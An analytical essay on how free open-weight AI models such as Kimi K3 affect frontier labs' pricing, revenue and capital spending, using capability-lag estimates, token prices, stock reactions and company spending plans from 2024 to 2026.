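Comparing two groups of firms over the same period cancels out news that affects both equally. If free models shrink the commercial reward for building the most advanced AI, they should hurt firms that depend on model sales more than firms that rent out chips, since customers of the chip firms need chips to run free models too.

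Comparing the share prices of model sellers and computing sellers after a free release can exaggerate the damage to model sellers, because the release may also help computing sellers. Suppose model sellers' shares fall 12% and computing sellers' fall 4%, but both would have fallen 7% without the release because of bad economic news. The release then lowered model sellers' shares by five percentage points and raised computing sellers' by three. The comparison would put the damage to model sellers at eight points instead of five.

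News that affects only one group causes a similar error. A change in the outlook for chips, like the one in July 2026, moves the share prices of computing sellers for reasons that may have little to do with free models. The groups are also hard to separate. Amazon sells computing but owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and develops its own models, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

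The comparison among Chinese companies is cleaner. Taboga contrasts Zhipu and MiniMax, which depend mainly on their models, with Alibaba and Tencent, which have other large businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when Kimi K3 came out, so for them he used futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, which may be too thinly traded to reveal much.

The same design can be used to study customers. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compares American firms with more and less exposure to generative AI around the release of DeepSeek's model. This comparison can show whether investors expected free models to help the businesses that use them, but not whether OpenAI will train its next model sooner.

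The best version of this test for racing would compare training budgets instead of share prices. If free models deter frontier investment, labs that depend on model sales should cut their budgets relative to equally capable labs inside companies with other income. But only a few such labs exist, so one company's change of strategy could account for the whole difference.

### Comparing product areas

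The third comparison is within a single lab. Free models match paid ones earlier in some kinds of work than in others, so a researcher can check whether the lab's investment changed more in the areas where free models caught up first. Axios gives a rough division in which businesses can use cheaper models for routine coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service, and keep the best ones for their hardest problems. If the intensifying view is right, labs will move effort towards the hard problems, where they can still charge extra.

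However, a lab can move effort without increasing it. Suppose a lab has 50 people working on customer service and 50 on scientific research. After a free model catches up in customer service, the lab moves 15 people to research. The research team now has 30 more people than the customer service team, but the lab still employs 100. The comparison would show a strong response to the free model even though total investment hadn't changed. Much of a lab's spending also can't be divided this way, because one training run produces a model that does both kinds of work.

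Free models may also catch up in an area because the leaders had already lost interest in it. If a lab stops improving its summaries in January and a free model matches them in June, the lab's low investment after June isn't a response to the free model. It is easy to mistake it for one when free developers target areas where the leaders have slowed down. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking investment from well before June, and by choosing the product areas and the test of "matching" before they look at what the lab spent.

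## Measuring how far frontier capability has become a commodity

By one broad measure, the best free model was about three months behind the best public closed one in early December 2026. This supports the claim that free models come close to the frontier, although they are further behind in some kinds of work. The evidence that their closeness lowers rents is weaker. AI has become much cheaper, but closed labs still charge extra for their best models, and much of the pressure on prices comes from other closed labs.

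### How to measure the lag

Researchers measure the open lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given free model and comparing their release dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index suits this because it combines many tests into one score and adjusts for how hard each test is. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed Google model released five months earlier, scores 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind.

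These scores are not very precise. Epoch's range for K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. K2.6's lag could therefore be anywhere from zero to more than eight months, so averages are more reliable. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. The later figure of four months corresponds to eight points on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap was five points by September 1, after Kimi K3 came out. At the same rate of progress, that is about two and a half months.

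Another approach compares the length of the tasks models can do. METR, a group that evaluates AI, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open models, fitted trends to METR's data and found that free models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so that lag meant the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best free one could. Free models' task length was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, free models would catch up in about 11 months.

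Forecasts of this kind have already gone wrong. Around June 2026, in *Prediction* (2026), the AI company Doubleword half-jokingly extended a trend line to show the gap closing around December 3. On December 3, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap at 93 days. The two used different indexes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On Raschka's index, K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

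The lag had been only 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. It then grew by a day every day because no better free model came out, so a lag measured on release day makes free models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. Moonshot released the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. If the next improvement also takes 100 days, the lag will rise from 64 days to 164, and the average will be 114 days.

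Release-day lags don't show a steady trend either. Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a closed lab makes a breakthrough, such as models that reason at length before they answer, and others then work out how to copy it. They found that the time free models took to catch up halved with each new era. But they measured the time to match the first closed model of each era, and the leading labs keep improving their models in the meantime, so free developers could copy each breakthrough twice as fast and still be as far behind the frontier.

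### Work in which the lag is longer

A single index hides large differences between kinds of work and between testers. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall estimate for one Chinese model by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, and Epoch have each compared free and closed models on cyber skills. Epoch also tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos.

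| What the testers measured | Free model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| Cyber skills (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best free models, September 2026 | About 7 |

AISI's earlier, internal tests had found a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months, so free models seem to be catching up there too.

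The measured lag also depends on the test, because developers can train for public tests, either on purpose or because the questions have spread across the web. The blog post *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that free models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. A business's own work is more like a secret test than a public one, so many customers probably face a longer lag than the one usually reported.

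### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, eleven days after announcing the model. K3 was then the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion at a time. It scored 57 on the main index of Artificial Analysis (2026), about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Mozilla, that was two points behind Fable 5 and three behind the leading closed model. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), developers who compared code for web pages without knowing which model had written it preferred K3's to that of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model.

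K3 also did well on at least one secret test. Artificial Analysis gave models realistic office tasks that call for things like spreadsheets and presentations, and K3 came second to Fable 5. It analyzed problems about as well but presented the results less well. On a different test of professional work, Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, that means experts would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Many customers would accept K3's weaker work for a large enough discount.

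They would be less likely to accept it in cybersecurity. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never took full control of the program, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

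The commentary *On Kimi K3* estimated that the model was at least four months behind the frontier overall, with six as its best guess, and suspected that benchmarks overstated its ability. It added that a four-month lag now means a bigger difference in ability than it used to, because the frontier is moving so fast.

K3 was also not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), up from $4 for K2.6. What a customer pays for a finished task depends on the number of tokens as well as their price:

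| Model | Cost per task on the main index |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (free weights) | $0.94 |
| GLM-5.2 (free weights) | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (free weights) | $0.04 |

These figures come from Artificial Analysis. On its office tasks, K3 even cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. So in July customers could choose a free model that was close to the frontier or one that was very cheap to run, but no free model was both, and rents won't fall much until customers have one that is.

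Customers can't easily save money by running K3 at lower effort. Artificial Analysis reports that K3 scores only 17 on its main index at the low-effort setting, compared with 44 at the best setting on the index's revised version. Downloading the weights doesn't avoid the cost either, because running the model requires dozens of AI chips. The license also restricts commercial use. If those restrictions keep hosting companies from undercutting Moonshot, the price will stay above the cost of supply even though the weights are free.

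Within days of announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American. A free rival puts less pressure on a closed lab's prices if customers who want to switch can't get access to it. Releasing the weights eased the shortage by letting other companies host K3, which may be part of why Moonshot released them.

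### How much K3 owed to distillation

*On Kimi K3* called the model "somewhat distilled". The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for the model's poor results on cyber attacks. That is plausible because a model trained on a stronger model's answers learns mostly from the kinds of answers its developers can collect, and closed labs' safeguards block many requests for help with attacks.

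Moonshot's next model complicates this explanation. A table in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) shows that three months after K3 scored 58% on a cyber test, K3.1 Pro scored 95%. K3.1 Pro shares K3's base and differs in its later training, so Moonshot evidently could improve K3's cyber skills quickly once it tried. However, the governments used a different test, and better distillation could also explain some of the improvement.

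A stronger reason to think K3 was more than a copy is that the design changes Moonshot credits for its efficiency can't have come from another model's answers. K3 probably benefited from both the design changes and another model's answers, but the weights don't show how much each contributed, because they don't show what text Moonshot trained on.

How much Moonshot relied on distillation affects how long free models will stay close to the frontier. A developer that depends on distillation can't copy a stronger model until it is released, so its lag can shrink but not disappear. The closed labs could also lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking customers who collect answers for training. Blocking them would make little difference if Moonshot's progress came mostly from its own research.

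### After the autumn releases

On October 23 Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its own service. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that day. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. No model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever ranked so high against the frontier. (K3's 57 in July came from an older version of the index, so Moonshot had not gone backwards.)

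By December 4, however, K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap in points had roughly quadrupled in six weeks, but K3.1 Pro was still only about three months behind. Someone judging by points alone would have concluded in October that frontier capability had become a commodity and in December that the closed labs had pulled ahead again.

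Even in October, the ranking depended on the task. In Franzen's figures from Artificial Analysis, K3.1 Pro scored 73% at automating business software, against 70% for Opus 5.5, but 25% on a hard physics test, against 32%. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38 on scientific computing tasks, against 63 for Opus 5.5 and 68 for GPT-6 Astra. A company that processes invoices could have treated the models as interchangeable, but a drug company probably could not. This fits the earlier suggestion that a leading developer keeps its profit only if enough customers need the extra ability.

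### What customers pay

The price of any given level of ability has fallen sharply, but that does not by itself show that labs' rents have fallen. Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold over 45 months, or by about two thirds each year. Village, a software company, estimates that a task that cost 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 cost about 2 cents by the end of October 2026. Labs earn their rents on the newest ability, however, and part of the fall in prices comes from cheaper chips and more efficient models, which also lower labs' costs.

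The price premium for the best model is better evidence. Mozilla reports that K3's list price was 30% of Fable 5's, which puts Fable 5 at about $50 per million output tokens. Customers were therefore paying more than three times as much for a model that scored two points higher. They may value those two points highly, or they may be paying for reliability and security certifications and to avoid the trouble of switching.

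Opus, Anthropic's next tier down, was under more pressure. K3 cost 40% less than Opus 4.8, which implies that Opus 4.8 cost about $25 and K3 about $15. In October Moonshot charged $10 for K3.1 Pro, which Willison notes was half the price of Opus 5.5, so Opus 5.5 cost $20. Both companies had cut their prices by about $5, and Anthropic still charged $10 more than Moonshot. Judging by list prices alone, free models may have lowered the price of Opus, but they did not reduce Anthropic's premium over Moonshot.

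List prices can understate how much more customers pay for the better model. Opus 5.5's list price was twice that of K3.1 Pro, but it cost 2.8 times as much per task, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news site Wikitree. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists K3.1 Pro's cost at $2.11 per task, which makes the difference about $3.80 per task.

Closed labs' cheaper products are now some of the strongest competition for free models. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets per task, ranging from 1% of GPT-5's cost to three times its cost. That model had open weights at 41% of the budgets in June 2026, but at only 3% by the end of October, the lowest share in almost three years of data. Two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, accounted for most of the drop.

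Village sells software that draws on this data, and its result depends on the range of budgets included. A wider range raises the October share to 16%, because tiny free models perform best at the lowest budgets. The calculation also weights each budget equally, however few customers have it, and leaves out savings by companies that run models on their own chips. Still, independent prices are consistent with the result. GPT-6.1 Sol had the same list price as K3.1 Pro in October, and in July K3 cost only about 10% less per task than OpenAI's best model.

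Open models have also lost this lead before, falling from the best buy at 52% of budgets in September 2025 to 30% by the end of that year. Village suggests that closed labs can distill their best models into cheap ones within weeks, as Anthropic did with Haiku 5.5 two weeks after Opus 5.5, and that their scale may let them serve each answer at lower cost.

This finding casts doubt on the claim that free models are the reason rents fall, but it doesn't show that rents are high. If OpenAI cut its prices because DeepSeek was taking its customers, free models lowered its rent even though customers ended up choosing OpenAI. If it cut them to compete with Anthropic and Google, its prices would have fallen without any free models. The timing of the cuts doesn't show which explanation is right, because every lab was releasing cheaper models throughout the period.

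Some prices have risen. DeepSeek raised its price for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times on August 16, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing. When computing is scarce, even a supplier whose model is no better than its rivals' can charge more than its costs. Some of the profit that appears to come from having the best model may therefore come from having enough chips.

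### Who uses free models

Free models are widely used, at least among software developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to whichever model they choose. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models, measured by tokens, had open weights. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the company whose models received the most requests. Cloutier and colleagues add that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was handling 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice as many as OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

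These numbers overstate the loss to the closed labs. People who use OpenRouter want to switch between models, while most large customers of OpenAI or Anthropic buy directly from the company and so don't appear in the data. The Fireworks comparison also compares August with March, in a market that was growing quickly. Finally, a model's share of tokens can differ greatly from its share of revenue. Suppose free models supply 80 million tokens at $1 a million and closed models supply 20 million at $20 a million. The free models have 80% of the use, but the closed ones receive $400 of the $480 that customers spend.

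In a survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, so half used both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely to make it from a trial into a finished product. Only 17% of developers complained that open models didn't perform well enough, while 27% mentioned the cost of computing and 23% the difficulty of deploying and hosting them. A lab can charge for hosting its model even when a free one is just as capable, but it doesn't need the best model to earn that income.

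### How long a model has to earn back its cost

A more direct measure of rents is the revenue a company has left after paying to serve its customers. According to Huxiu's summary of Anthropic's prospectus, computing costs were 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all that computing had gone to serving customers, Anthropic would have had about $8.5 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue left, or $1.4 billion a month, which is more than a company selling a pure commodity would have.

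However, a healthy margin on each sale is not yet a rent, because it also has to repay the cost of training. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion to train a model, which then earns $2 billion a month in gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers). That monthly profit seems reasonable for a leading lab, judging by Anthropic's figures. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's sales at more than $65 billion a year by August. At the same margin, that would leave about $2.8 billion a month, though from all its models together.

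The table shows how much the new model earns if a free one matches it after two, four or nine months. In the middle column, the lab earns nothing from the model once it is matched. In the last column, some customers stay, and the lab earns $0.5 billion a month until a year after release.

| Free model catches up after | Earnings if all customers leave | Earnings if some stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $4 billion | $9 billion |
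| 4 months | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| 9 months | $18 billion | $19.5 billion |

If every customer leaves, the lab needs a five-month lead to break even, so a nine-month lead repays the $10 billion and a four-month lead doesn't. If some customers stay, four months is enough but two is not. Estimates of how far open models lag in 2026 fall mostly between two and six months, so the lab's prospects in this example depend at least as much on how many customers stay as on which estimate is right.

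In June 2026, Dean Ball described the same window, the few months in which a frontier model earns money, and said that each week of delay shortens it (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the example, a week is worth about $460 million. Ball was complaining about government limits on who could use new models, but a free model that arrives a week sooner costs the lab the same amount.

The calculation assumes that a free model ends the earning period, but in 2026 the developer's own next model often ended it first. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and on that day the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were still closed, by Mozilla's count. No free model had caught up with Fable 5 when Fable 5.1 took over its best-paying customers. If Anthropic had needed to recover the whole cost of Fable 5 while it was the company's best model, it would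 have had less than three months, with or without competition from Moonshot. Free models still affect what Anthropic can charge for Fable 5.1, because customers will compare it with the best model they can download.

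## Reading capital spending after Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. By the end of October 2026, they planned to spend up to $740 billion that year, according to company figures collected in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Free models improved quickly over the same period, so they haven't stopped capital spending from growing. They may still have slowed its growth, which is all that Ball's narrower claim requires.

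The table compares the capital spending Alphabet planned just before three strong free model releases with what it announced just after them. Alphabet is a good company to follow because it sells closed models and updates investors every quarter.

| Free release | Alphabet's plan before | Plan at its next earnings call | What it spent that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | About $12 billion or more a quarter | Unchanged | $52.5 billion |
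| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | A smaller percentage rise than in 2024 | $75 billion for 2025 | About $91 billion |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | $180–190 billion for 2026 | $195–205 billion | Up to $205 billion still planned in October |

Alphabet kept or raised its capital spending plan each time, but one company did cut its plan. The reasons companies gave are more informative than whether their plans rose or fell.

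### Llama in 2023 and 2024

Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023. Eight days later it cut its planned capital spending for the year from $30–33 billion to $27–30 billion, and it ended up spending about $28 billion. Meta attributed the cut to savings on non-AI servers and to late projects and deliveries that pushed some costs into 2024. Meta was also giving the model away rather than reacting to a free rival, so the cut is weak evidence that free models reduce spending.

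Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. Within a week, it raised its capital spending plan for the year from $30–37 billion to $35–40 billion to build AI infrastructure faster. It spent about $39 billion that year.

Llama 3.1, whose largest version was only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, is a better test. It came out on July 23, 2024, the same day Pichai said on Alphabet's call that investing too little was the greater risk. Alphabet could hardly have changed its budget that day, although Meta had said in April that it was training the model. For the rest of the year Alphabet spent $13–14 billion a quarter, close to what it had already planned. Companies were still working out how much computing AI would need, so these figures wouldn't reveal a small effect of Llama on their budgets.

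### DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025

A week after DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* puts the loss in the company's value at more than half a trillion dollars. Investors seem to have feared that if DeepSeek could train a good model so cheaply, other developers would need far fewer chips.

The companies that buy the chips didn't act as if they agreed. In October 2024, Alphabet told investors that its spending would probably grow by a smaller percentage in 2025 than in 2024, when it grew 63%. Eight days after Nvidia's fall, Alphabet announced a plan to spend $75 billion, up 43%. It raised the plan to $85 billion in July, as PYMNTS's *Pichai* reported, and raised it again in October. Its spending for the year grew about 74%, more than it had expected before R1.

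On January 24, after R1 came out but before Nvidia's shares fell, Meta announced that it planned to spend $60–65 billion. It kept to that plan at its earnings call the next week, and by October the low end had risen to $70 billion, according to TrendForce. Microsoft had planned to spend about $80 billion in the year to June 2025 and told investors that growth would slow after that. In October it said spending would go up instead. Keegan reported quarterly spending of $34.9 billion, 74% more than a year earlier.

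These companies mostly explained the increases by demand. Pichai cited demand from cloud customers, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, cited accelerating demand and a growing backlog of signed contracts. Asked about DeepSeek on Meta's January call, Zuckerberg thought it was too early to say what it meant for capital spending, but he still expected having a lot of computing power to be an advantage, partly because serving users takes so much of it.

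This record is hard to reconcile with a large deterrent effect on total spending. If the investors who sold Nvidia were right, R1's free release and its very low reported training cost should both have made companies more cautious. But the record doesn't rule out a small effect, because R1 also helped popularize models that reason at length before answering, which use much more computing per answer. R1 could have reduced what companies expected to earn from models while giving them a new reason to buy chips.

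### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The four companies had already raised their 2026 plans in April, from about $670 billion to $725 billion, according to AllMind, a financial news service.

| Company | Plan for 2026 in April | Plan for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $180–190 billion | Up to $205 billion |
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Meta | $125–145 billion | Up to $145 billion |
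| Microsoft | $190 billion | About $170 billion |
| Total, using the upper figures | $725 billion | $740 billion |

Microsoft, the apparent exception, lowered its forecast to $175 billion in July, mostly because it had changed how it accounts for long leases on data centers. Fewer of those leases will now count as capital spending, according to CFO Dive, and Microsoft said its underlying plans were unchanged. If we add the $15 billion back, the four companies' plans rose by $30 billion between April and October.

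Capital spending was set to grow by $330 billion from 2025 to 2026, and companies had planned $315 billion of that increase before Moonshot announced K3. Anyone who cites the whole increase as proof that K3 didn't discourage investment is mostly citing decisions companies had already made.

Spending plans rose by $55 billion in April alone and by only $15–30 billion in the six months afterwards, which a supporter of the calming view could cite as evidence. But companies have less room to change a year's spending once half of it is over, so plans for 2027 would be better evidence. Alphabet said in April that it expected a significant increase in 2027 (Fortune, 2026), and it repeated this on its earnings call of July 22, 2026, six days after the K3 announcement.

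On the same call, Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company had raised its 2026 plan mainly because new capacity was arriving sooner. If so, Alphabet already wanted the equipment, and the increase is better evidence of faster supply than of how K3 affected its demand. Meta (2026) raised only the low end of its range, from $125 billion to $130 billion. It had spent $50.9 billion in the first half, so it would need to spend at least $79 billion in the second half to reach $130 billion.

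### How investors reacted to K3

On July 17, the day after the announcement, Nvidia fell 2.2%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026) reported that SoftBank, which investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, lost 9%, and that Z.ai, a Chinese developer of free models that compete with Kimi, lost almost 30%. These falls fit the idea that a strong free model hurts companies that sell models more than it hurts companies that sell chips. They also suggest that developers of free models compete with one another for revenue.

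However, a lot else happened that week. Investors had been worrying about chip stocks for weeks, according to AP's *AI stocks keep falling, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). The main index of American chip companies was already more than 18% below its recent high before trading opened on July 17, according to 卜's *Kimi K3再掀“DeepSeek时刻*. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7% that day, but it had just announced plans to spend up to $64 billion on new capacity, more than investors expected. SoftBank's shares trade in Tokyo, where the whole market fell about 4%.

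Nvidia's shares fell 17% after R1 but only 2% after K3, although K3 was closer to the frontier. Gordon reports that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model this good for another six months, which makes it less likely that investors saw K3 coming. The fall was probably smaller partly because K3 came without a claim of very cheap training. Investors had also seen companies keep buying chips after R1, so they had less reason to expect another free model to stop the buying.

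### What the totals mix together

Capital spending pays for chips that serve customers as well as chips that train new models. *Open vs. closed models* (2026), an article by the investment firm Vontobel, cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that serving users will take about two thirds of AI computing in 2026, up from one third in 2023. If half of the $410 billion in 2025 went to training, and a third of the $740 billion in 2026 does, spending on training would rise from $205 billion to $247 billion, or about 20%, while total spending rose by 80%. The real numbers will differ, since some of the money has nothing to do with AI.

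Pichai told analysts on July 22 that Alphabet first sets aside the chips it needs to compete at the frontier, and that the amount depends on how the frontier moves. Alphabet had recently begun its largest training run so far, for Gemini 4, which it must have been preparing long before K3. Rivals' progress therefore influences how much computing Alphabet devotes to training, which sounds like racing. But OpenAI and Anthropic were the rivals setting the pace, and a free model a few months behind them wouldn't raise the amount Alphabet sets aside.

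Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that cloud customers can't use the chips the company gives to its researchers, according to SiliconANGLE. If enough customers want to rent chips to run free models, those models could therefore discourage frontier research at a cloud company without reducing its profits.

Cloud companies have good reason to welcome free models. In a podcast, analysts at the investment bank William Blair (2026) pointed out that an American business that chooses a Chinese model will most likely run it on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's computers. More developers also make cloud companies less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic as customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that free AI is good for chips and data centers. So when these companies keep building after a free release, they may simply expect it to bring them more business. Their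 spending is weak evidence of whether a lab that depends on model sales for its income still wants to train the next model.

Vontobel adds that this lasts only while computing is scarce. Cloud companies can all download the same model and charge customers to run it, so if computing were plentiful, they would have to undercut one another.

Much of the spending also goes towards orders that customers have already placed. Google Cloud's *backlog*, the value of contracts that customers have signed but Google hasn't yet fulfilled, grew as follows:

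| End of | Google Cloud backlog |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $155 billion |
| December 2025 | $240 billion |
| March 2026 | $460 billion |
| June 2026 | $514 billion |

All of this was in place before K3. Alphabet expects to turn just over half of the June total into revenue within two years, so it has to build much of the capacity for those contracts whatever Moonshot publishes. Microsoft had $678 billion of such contracts at the end of June. A change of mind in July 2026 would probably affect contracts signed in late 2026 and data centers that open in 2027 or later.

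Finally, part of the increase pays for higher prices rather than extra computing power. Microsoft's April plan of $190 billion included about $25 billion for the rising cost of memory chips and other parts, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### Whether cheaper AI means more computing

When engines became more efficient in the 19th century, Britain burned more coal, because cheaper power made engines worth using for many more things. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it in 1865. Nadella invoked it on the day Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, and investors made the same argument about K3. *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3* (Lango, 2026) took Moonshot's shortage of chips after the launch as a sign that cheaper models would increase demand for data centers.

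Total spending rises after a price cut only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves and people use three times as much, spending goes up by half. If they use one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter.

The usage data seem to support the argument. Vontobel cites card payments handled by Ramp, a business payments company, which show that businesses used about ten times as many tokens as a year and a half earlier and spent more than four times as much on them. This implies that the average price of a token fell by up to 60%. At Google, outside developers were using 22 billion tokens a minute by July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

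But models also got much better over that period, and businesses began to use agents, which call a model many times to finish one task. Suppose better models alone would have raised use fivefold at the old price, and lower prices then doubled it. Use would rise tenfold, as it did in Ramp's data. Spending would have risen fivefold without the price cut but only fourfold with it, so cheaper AI would have reduced spending. If better models alone would have raised use only threefold, the same tenfold rise would mean the price cut increased spending. Both cases fit the data, and to choose between them we would need to know how customers respond to price when the model stays the same.

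The Ramp data has smaller problems too. It covers mostly midsize American companies, and a few heavy users account for much of the growth. Tokens are also a poor measure of computing, because a small model needs far fewer chips than a large one to produce a token.

William Blair's analysts compare AI with cloud computing. Amazon has cut its cloud prices about 130 times since 2006, and its cloud business now brings in around $200 billion a year. That is a good reason to expect demand for AI to respond strongly to price in the long run, although businesses also moved to the cloud for other reasons.

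Even if the Jevons argument is right, customers could use nearly all the extra computing to run models that already exist. Free models could therefore increase chip sales and reduce frontier training at the same time.

### What happened to Anthropic's finances

Labs that live on model sales should feel a free rival first. In a securities filing on November 2, 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, when K3 came out, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth had slowed. Revenue rose 47% from the quarter before, after rising 144% in the second quarter. Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million, having made an operating profit in the second quarter. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that can convert into shares.)

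Anthropic mainly blamed this on expensive short-term contracts for computing, though losing customers to a free rival could look the same. An earlier forecast supports Anthropic's explanation. In July, *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic would earn $1 billion before interest and taxes in the third quarter, a margin of about 6%. That implies revenue of roughly $17 billion, which is what Anthropic reported, so the surprise was in its costs. K3 may have led Anthropic to lower some prices or lose some customers, but not by enough to push revenue well below that forecast. Growth of 47% in a quarter would also mean nearly fivefold growth if it lasted a year.

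High computing costs put pressure on a lab differently from free models. If a lab's margins shrink because chips are scarce, the owners of the chips gain, and a free rival faces the same shortage. Thinner margins at Anthropic are therefore not a sign of commoditization, at least for this quarter.

The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. Anthropic has to keep growing to meet these obligations, because if it had to pay them in equal parts over ten years, it would owe almost $90 billion a year.

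A lab in that position can't respond to a free model by spending less, because it has already promised to pay for the chips. It needs a product that customers will pay extra for, and the most obvious one is a better model. Anthropic therefore resembles the lab that would rather hold back but pushes ahead to avoid going bankrupt. But Anthropic chose to make these commitments when free models were only months behind, so it evidently didn't expect those models to ruin its business.

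### Where spending, prices and funding fell

01.AI, a Chinese startup founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, is the clearest example of a company leaving frontier training. In January 2025 it stopped training very large models and moved the team into Alibaba's cloud business. 心怡 traces this decision to a price war that began in May 2024, when DeepSeek offered its model for about a hundredth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Alibaba then cut prices by up to 97%, and Baidu made its main models free. Startups were paying more to run their models than the large companies charged customers, so they would lose money on every sale if they matched those prices.

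This is close to what the calming view predicts, and to what theory predicts for a firm that has fallen behind. DeepSeek published its weights, so a free model did help to start the price war. But the large companies could sustain it with their earnings from cloud services, and they would have threatened 01.AI just as much if nobody had published any weights. By August 2025, more than 70% of 17 suppliers in one survey were raising prices, so some of the pressure on the remaining developers eased after weaker ones had left.

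Some falls in price and profit had causes other than open-weight models. According to 心怡, OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025 after Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to matching it for a quarter of the price. The same article reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% to 33% in 2025 because it was serving hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying.

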